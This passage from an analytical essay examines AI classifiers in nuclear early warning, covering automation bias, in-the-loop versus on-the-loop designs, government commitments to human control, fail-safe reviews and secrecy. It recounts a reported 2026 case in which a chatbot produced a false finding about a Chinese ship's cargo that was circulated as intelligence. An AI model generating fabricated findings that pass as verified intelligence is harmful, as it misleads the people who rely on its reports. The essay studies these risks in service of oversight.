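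Another worry is that machine learning might help an opponent find submarines or mobile missiles, which would make their owner less confident that it could retaliate after a first strike. Shanahan argues that this could increase incentives to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues expect that the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will tolerate the riskiest automation. Horowitz and colleagues also doubt that finding targets would be enough, because an attacker has to keep track of all of them until its weapons arrive. A country could develop a filter for missile tracks without developing tools to find submarines, so this worry is a reason to be careful about AI-assisted tracking of an opponent's forces, and only indirectly a reason to reject better warning.

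Shanahan adds that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command system could be destabilising. An opponent can't inspect the software, so it might overestimate the machine's influence. The state could explain how it uses classifiers, but its opponent would have little way of checking.

Shanahan thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in launching, probably outweigh the benefits. Someone who agrees with him could still want a better filter for false tracks, provided the country used it to dismiss alarms and did not decide any earlier.

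### Whether leaders would use the extra minutes to wait

The most serious doubt about better classification is whether leaders would use the time it saves to check the warning. A faster label doesn't change when the missiles arrive, so in principle every minute saved can go to the decision. But military staff have good reasons to want some of those minutes for getting bombers and the president to safety. Bombers that take off two minutes sooner are more likely to escape, and so is a president who boards a helicopter sooner. These steps protect the country if the attack is real, but they are also the ones an opponent is most likely to detect. Cotton told the Senate that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", which suggests that at least some of the benefit is meant to be faster decisions.

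Opponents can also cancel out the time gained from better warning. If a country gained three more minutes to decide, its opponent could move submarines closer or build weapons that arrive sooner. The country would then have the same time to decide as before, but would depend more on its classifier.

Governments can set an earliest time for a decision as well as a latest one. For example, officers could be free to brief the president on a satellite label but barred from recommending a launch until a radar had reported. This would keep the benefit of early notice while preserving dual phenomenology, the requirement that two different types of sensor confirm an attack. But a competent attacker might destroy or jam the radars first, so planners would want an exception for when the radars are silent. If a radar failure coincided with a false satellite alarm, the exception would apply, and officers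 would have only the satellite label when they most needed confirmation. A rule without the exception would be safer for a country that can wait for impact before deciding.

### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Wargames and surveys could test some of these claims, but the closest experiments have varied other factors. Schneider and colleagues varied cyber vulnerabilities in a wargame. Schwartz and Horowitz varied the automation of a nuclear launch, which is a much more drastic use of software than sorting alarms.

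Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. They were randomly assigned a vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. Respondents found explicit threats more credible than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. All three groups provided some evidence that automation made a threat even more credible or effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

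Members of the public also thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use, but there was no significant difference among the politicians. Politicians may worry less about accidents, or the sample may have included too few of them to detect a difference. Automated threats also had disadvantages for the country making them. Compared with vague threats, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending.

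The results suggest that a government might gain from letting opponents believe its response is automatic, which would worsen Shanahan's problem of perception. They are weak evidence about warning labels, because the respondents judged another country's threat and had no alarm to assess. The survey also covered only one imagined crisis, in one country, and set no deadline.

A more direct experiment would give crisis teams the same ambiguous missile track and the same stated probability of attack, and vary whether the label came from software or a duty officer. Some teams would get the label two minutes earlier than others. The researchers could count how many teams used the extra time to wait for radar and how many launched their bombers.

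### The Chinese ship report of spring 2026

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report prepared with a chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

The fullest summary is Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. By this account, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked at the report more closely, learned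 how the analyst had produced it and found the mistake.

Almost all of this depends on unnamed sources, and summaries of CNN's story differ on how many sources supported one important detail. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the lower number.

| Part of the story | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The military moved towards intercepting the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air | Two of the sources according to Hindustan Times, all four according to Ynetnews |
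| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One unnamed source |
| What the ship was really carrying | Unknown (CNN could not find out) |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool | Unknown |
| Official confirmation or denial | None found; the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN |

Four sources give the story more support than one would, but they may have learned of the episode from the same briefing or colleague. The story is plausible and detailed but still unconfirmed.

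If the account is accurate, it shows how the uncertainty behind a label can disappear without anyone hiding it. A guess about some cargo appeared in the standard format, and officers treated it like any other intelligence report. A year earlier, Shanahan had warned that generative AI used outside nuclear command could shape assessments that later influence nuclear decisions, sometimes without attribution. He recommended that leaders require disclosure of any such use in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would have helped here only if it had led somebody to check the manifest, which officials eventually did anyway. Officials also told CNN that there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations.

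The case is weaker evidence about missile warning. The software was a language model interpreting documents and intercepted signals, while a missile-warning classifier sorts sensor tracks much like thousands it has already processed. No confidence score has been reported, so the case does not show whether a calibrated one would have made officials more careful. They also probably had hours between receiving the report and the planned boarding, while a warning crew would have to find a similar mistake in minutes.

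Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. For a boarding to lead to that, China would first have had to respond with force, and both governments would then have had to pass up many chances to stop before either used nuclear weapons. But a clash at sea would have made later warnings harder to judge, because a real attack would have been more likely and more forces would have been moving.

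### Old data at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Early discussion focused on AI because the US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to help choose targets.

The error seems to have begun with an outdated label in a database. The United States had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building later, but nobody updated the database.

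AI's role appears to have been indirect. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This resembles an error of omission. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

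American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which left less time to find the mistake. It is also unclear whether staff carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind the target. In October 2026 the Pentagon said its investigation was ongoing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the claim that staff relied too heavily on AI depends on what unnamed officials have told reporters.

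## Human oversight of automated labelling

At Minab, people seem to have kept control of the order to strike but relied on an outdated label. Something similar could happen with a nuclear warning, because a president who alone decides whether to launch has no control over the label that prompted the call.

A leader who controls the launch order can veto a launch after a false positive, provided they realise that the warning may be false. This veto doesn't help with a false negative, because nobody calls the leader about a real missile that the software has labelled as a forest fire.

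### What governments have promised

Several public commitments to human control cover only the order to use nuclear weapons, not early warning. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Software could label every alarm in both countries without breaching that statement. India took the same position at the UN in October 2026, when its delegate said that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*).

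US law is similarly narrow. According to the Federation of American Scientists, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons must require "positive human actions", even where AI supports deterrence. The policy does not cover the warning that leads to that decision.

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use (quoted in Su, Wan et al., 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*). France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a similar promise in a joint paper that year. "Informing" plausibly covers early warning, because few things inform a launch decision more directly than how an alarm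 is labelled. But no government has fully spelled out which actions are critical, and an official could argue that removing obvious false tracks is not one of them. The American promise is also a matter of policy, so a later administration can drop it without asking Congress.

According to Shanahan, similar wording appeared in a draft of the 2023 US-led political declaration on military AI, but the final text does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had objected to the wording. They feared that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

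*Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) describes a bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu that would require human oversight of all processes informing and executing a launch, and would enforce this by denying funding to fully autonomous systems. A warning classifier with a person nominally in charge would probably still qualify for funding.

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. In American usage, "nuclear command, control and communications" includes early warning. Su and colleagues note that in China the term refers mainly to command-and-control software, so governments could read the demand differently.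 The Assembly also listed automation bias and shorter response times among its concerns, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish their policies.

None of the states that would have to comply with the resolution voted for it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly passed it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. France and the United Kingdom opposed the resolution even though it cited their own earlier promise. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state either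 voted against it or abstained.

Klare quotes the American delegation's complaint about "creating a global governance regime", but the delegation was explaining its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general. It may have opposed the nuclear resolution for the same reason.

Diplomacy in 2026 added little that applies to early warning. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese account added that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes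 that none of this includes enforcement or verification. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). These might help a warning centre more than a general principle would, if officials could use them to ask about an unexplained launch.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military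 AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. It is unclear whether labelling a track counts as a "military decision".

### What control over a label would involve

Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October 2026 that AI was entering early-warning systems, among many other areas, and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026)). This is difficult partly because there is no agreed definition of control over a label.

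Talks on autonomous conventional weapons offer a starting point. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report in which states said that operators need enough information about the weapon and the situation, and must be able to use their own judgement, limit the system's tasks, change its objectives and switch it off. A missile-warning crew that met this standard could do far more than approve the classifier's labels. The crew would know the classifier's error rates and could review the tracks it had dismissed, block certain labels and keep working with the classifier turned off.

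Nuclear-armed states have not accepted such a list for warning systems, and they disagree about it even for conventional weapons. Britain says human involvement should depend on the context, the United States prefers to talk about human judgement, and Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement".

### Six ways to keep the analyst's check useful

Designers can do a lot to improve human oversight without a treaty. No published study seems to have tested the following measures on missile-warning crews, so the evidence is indirect and the estimates of how long they take are rough.

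Perhaps the simplest safeguard is to make the analyst record her own probability before the software shows its label. The label then cannot influence her first judgement, and the centre gets a record of how well she does alone. The aircraft-identification experiments, in which people answered first, offer some indirect support. If each judgement took a minute, the 217 tracks a day implied by the Space Force's figures would take 3.6 hours. The 24,000 alerts of a quiet day at the Illinois centre would take 400 hours, so a security team could do this only for a sample, or for alerts it was about to escalate. The measure fails if the queue reveals the label, because an analyst who sees only the tracks that passed a filter, or sees them in order of suspicion, already knows roughly what the label will be.

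A score of 0.97 is more useful to the analyst if the screen also shows which sensors contributed, when each last reported and which of them share equipment. NORAD's own fix after June 1980, a display of its outgoing messages, worked on a similar principle. Research findings are mixed. Across many experiments, showing people an AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well the people and the AI performed together, but a confidence score alone gives little information about where it came from. Reading a good display might take ten seconds. Tracing data by hand takes much longer, and Guerra warns that this could cancel out the speed the military bought the software to gain. A display can also mislead, because a clear explanation of a wrong label may make the analyst more confident in it.

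A classifier that can abstain leaves doubtful cases unlabelled, but earlier tests showed that some classifiers almost never abstain when they should. One that does may abstain most when the crew is busiest. For example, if it abstains on 10% of 217 tracks on an ordinary day, the crew must label 22 unaided. If a crisis brings 1,000 tracks and their unfamiliarity raises the abstention rate to 50%, the crew must label 500. At two minutes each, the work grows from about 45 minutes to almost 17 hours. A centre would need reserve staff or a rule for which unresolved tracks to examine first.

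The best historical evidence supports keeping one sensor path free of the classifier. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed false attack warnings within minutes because they could look at data directly from satellites and radars. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that decision-makers should always be able to check AI against independent sources, and that warning systems should still work if the AI fails. He also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. That would limit the damage from one bad archive, but not from a faulty sensor that feeds them all. Using a classifier-free radar path means waiting minutes for a missile to rise above the horizon, and crews have to spend hours practising with unfiltered data. The path would probably fail through neglect, because managers would be tempted to cut the staff who watched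 it if the filtered display was right every day for five years.

A centre can also insert test alarms to find out what its analysts and classifiers miss. Airport-security machines similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. One test alarm in each of three daily shifts would produce about 1,100 results a year, enough to distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 3%. At five minutes each, the tests would take only 15 minutes a day.

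Test data may leak into the live warning system, as they did in November 1979 and twice in March 1980. Also, if a crew sees a simulated mass attack every week and the yearly chance of a real one is 1 in 1,000, the odds that such a display is real are 1 to 52,000, so a sensible crew would learn to assume it was a test. It is therefore safer to limit test alarms to single ambiguous tracks and run full attacks only in a separate simulator.

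The last measure is to log every override, along with the score, the analyst's first judgement and what the event turned out to be. The log should also include the labels the analyst accepted, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the overrides improve on the classifier. Without such records, a centre ends up like NORAD before June 1980, unable to say how often its equipment had produced false data. Software can record most of this automatically, though typing a reason might take 30 seconds. These reasons may not be very useful, since the security staff tested by Moosmann and colleagues could rarely justify even their correct decisions. A log can also discourage overrides if analysts think managers will use it to assign blame.

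### Permission to raise and permission to dismiss

Cautious designers might let a classifier raise alarms but never dismiss them. Such a classifier can add false positives to the queue, but it cannot remove a real attack that another detector has found. If it could also dismiss alarms, it could cause false negatives by closing the alarm for a real attack before anyone looks.

Extra alarms take up the crew's attention, so the first design may be less safe than it sounds. In the invented example below, existing detectors pick up 98% of launches, and the crew gets worse at recognising launches as the queue of alarms grows.

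| | Launches that reach the crew | Share of those the crew recognises | Launches recognised overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| Classifier may only raise alarms | 99% | 93% | 92% |
| Classifier may dismiss alarms | 97% | 99% | 96% |

The classifier that only raises alarms finds half of the launches the detectors missed, but the crew recognises fewer launches overall because it has more false tracks to deal with. With the classifier that dismisses alarms, the crew recognises more launches overall, even though the classifier dismisses 1% of the real launches it screens. On these numbers, the crew would continue to recognise more until the classifier dismissed about 4% of them.

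A classifier's mistakes may not be spread evenly across missile types, so its average error rate can mislead. A filter that discards 1% of launches could be discarding every launch of one new missile, which is the missile an enemy would choose. If a classifier is allowed to dismiss alarms, the crew should be able to see the dismissed tracks, someone should check a sample of them, and commanders should be able to suspend dismissals in a crisis, when the data are least like the classifier's training data. The same conditions should apply when the classifier lowers an alarm's priority, because a busy crew may never reach it.

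Software's authority to raise alarms also needs a limit. Calling the duty officers' attention to a track takes a few minutes of their time. Convening a threat assessment conference is more serious, since in June 1980 that step alone required an airborne command post to prepare for take-off. Software could reasonably be allowed to alert the officers without a person's approval, but not to convene a conference.

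### One alert with a five-minute deadline

Suppose a satellite reports an ambiguous track and senior officers need an assessment within five minutes. The classifier produces a label after five seconds in each of these workflows.

| Workflow | What happens to the label | What the analyst can do | If she is still undecided at five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in the loop | It waits for her approval | Approve or reject it | The officers receive nothing |
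| Human on the loop | It goes to the officers at once | Withdraw or correct it | The label stands |
| Automated | It goes to the officers at once | Read the record afterwards | The label stands |

The first two workflows differ mainly in what happens if the analyst does nothing. When she is in the loop, her delay can keep a correct warning from reaching the officers, whereas when she is on the loop, a wrong warning stands until she withdraws it, and the officers may already have acted on it.

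If a proper check takes three minutes, she can finish it whether she is in the loop or on it. But if ten tracks arrive together, she has time to check only one. If she is in the loop, the other nine are still waiting when the deadline passes. If she is on the loop, nine unchecked labels go to the officers, so the labelling of those nine is automated in practice. She could meet the deadline in the loop by approving all ten without looking, but that would also automate the labelling in practice. The Federation of American Scientists makes the related point that deference to the machine can turn the person who makes the final decision into an observer.

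A better default would be to send "unresolved" at the deadline, with the evidence gathered so far. The officers would then at least know that nobody had checked the track. A buyer should ask about this default, especially because the Defense Innovation Unit wants software that works in all three modes.

Some countries would have much less than five minutes. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, which is too short for an analyst to complete a three-minute check. Software could label the track, but the flight path does not show whether the warhead is nuclear. Forces that could survive the impact would help Pakistan more than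 faster labelling would.

### Fail-safe reviews and risk limits

A nuclear fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues report that the United States carried one out in 2022, and they recommend that future reviews consider AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold such reviews periodically. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including the assumptions that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. This argument is reasonable when applied to warning classifiers, since nobody can test one on a real nuclear attack.

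The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard framework for assessing AI in nuclear systems. Strategic Command, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the NNSA (the nuclear-weapons agency) and two Pentagon policy offices would write it. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it, with stricter oversight of warning software than of, for example, programs that model ageing warheads. Testers would attack each system to find weaknesses in the software and its operators. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for the arsenal. One weakness is that Strategic Command would help to judge software it wants to use.

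Saltini and Pan instead propose a numerical limit on risk, borrowed from civil nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large radioactive release from a reactor, and it left operators some freedom in how to achieve such goals. Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear-armed states could likewise agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, 1 in 10 million a year, whatever technology they use.

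To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree. This starts with an initial failure, such as a false attack label, and branches at each safeguard that might catch it:

**yearly risk = false attack labels per year × chance that every safeguard fails**

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is one false attack label a year. An automatic comparison with raw sensor data misses it one time in 1,000. The crew then wrongly accepts it one time in 10, the conference one time in 100, and the leader orders a launch one time in 100. The risk of a mistaken launch is 1 in 100 million a year, well within the limit.

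Suppose the crew sees the label first and accepts it 80% of the time, and the conference treats the crew's agreement as a second opinion and accepts it half the time. The risk rises to 1 in 250,000, or 40 times the limit. In both cases, a person is involved at every step. Saltini and Pan therefore say that promises of human control without such a limit offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

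Nobody knows the real numbers for those branches. Saltini and Pan concede that the method is weak on human and organisational failures, which changed the result here, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Experience can't establish the risk either, because by the 3/n rule, showing that it is below 1 in 10 million a year would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. The tree may also leave out branches. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and says that no current model can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis. Event trees are still useful for comparing two designs and finding the weakest safeguard, but a certificate based on one would be little evidence that a system meets the limit.

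### The secrecy objection

Outsiders cannot check most safeguards for human control. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that there is no simple way to verify a promise of such control. A government could show inspectors one version of its software and run another, or change the version after they left. The General Assembly asked states to report on their safeguards voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", which lets each state decide what to withhold. Even the report of an independent fail-safe review may never be made public.

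Governments have good reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy who knew a classifier's threshold could design a missile to stay below it. Higgins nevertheless favours more openness about AI in nuclear systems, because states that imagine the worst about each other may race to automate.

But secrecy need not rule out every check. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater published how many warning conferences the United States had held and what had caused the false alerts, and Congress's auditors published a report on NORAD's computers the following year. The Space Force could likewise publish how many tracks a classifier dismissed, how many dismissals a person reviewed and how many turned out to be wrong. Reviewers with security clearances who worked for neither the builder nor the user could examine the thresholds in private. These checks might reassure Congress and the American public, but they would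 do much less to reassure Russia or China, which would have to take the figures on trust.

### When a wrong decision can be undone

Intrusion response needs less human approval because defenders can often reverse a mistake. If software wrongly isolates a laptop, its owner loses access to the network until somebody reconnects it. Suppose the lost work costs $200 and leaving a real intruder connected costs $500,000. Under the expected-cost rule, the software should isolate the machine if the chance of an intrusion is above about one in 2,500.

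Human approval can also be too slow. The intruder who entered the Illinois centre in 2021 was downloading files two minutes after connecting, so an analyst with five minutes to approve isolation could have met the deadline and still acted too late. Isolating first and reviewing afterwards makes sense here, provided someone does the review.

Some automatic responses are harder to undo. Reconnecting a hospital monitor does not help a patient who needed it while it was offline, and deleted files may be gone for good. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to make an organisation disconnect its own servers. Security teams can reduce these risks by exempting critical machines from automatic isolation and capping how many others the software may isolate in an hour. A computer that carries missile warnings should be exempt, because isolating it could stop those warnings from reaching the crew.

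Some nuclear precautions are also reversible. Crews can shut down a bomber's engines, and commanders can recall bombers after take-off, though they cannot recall missiles after launch. But cancelling the alarm does not undo an opponent's response to the take-off.
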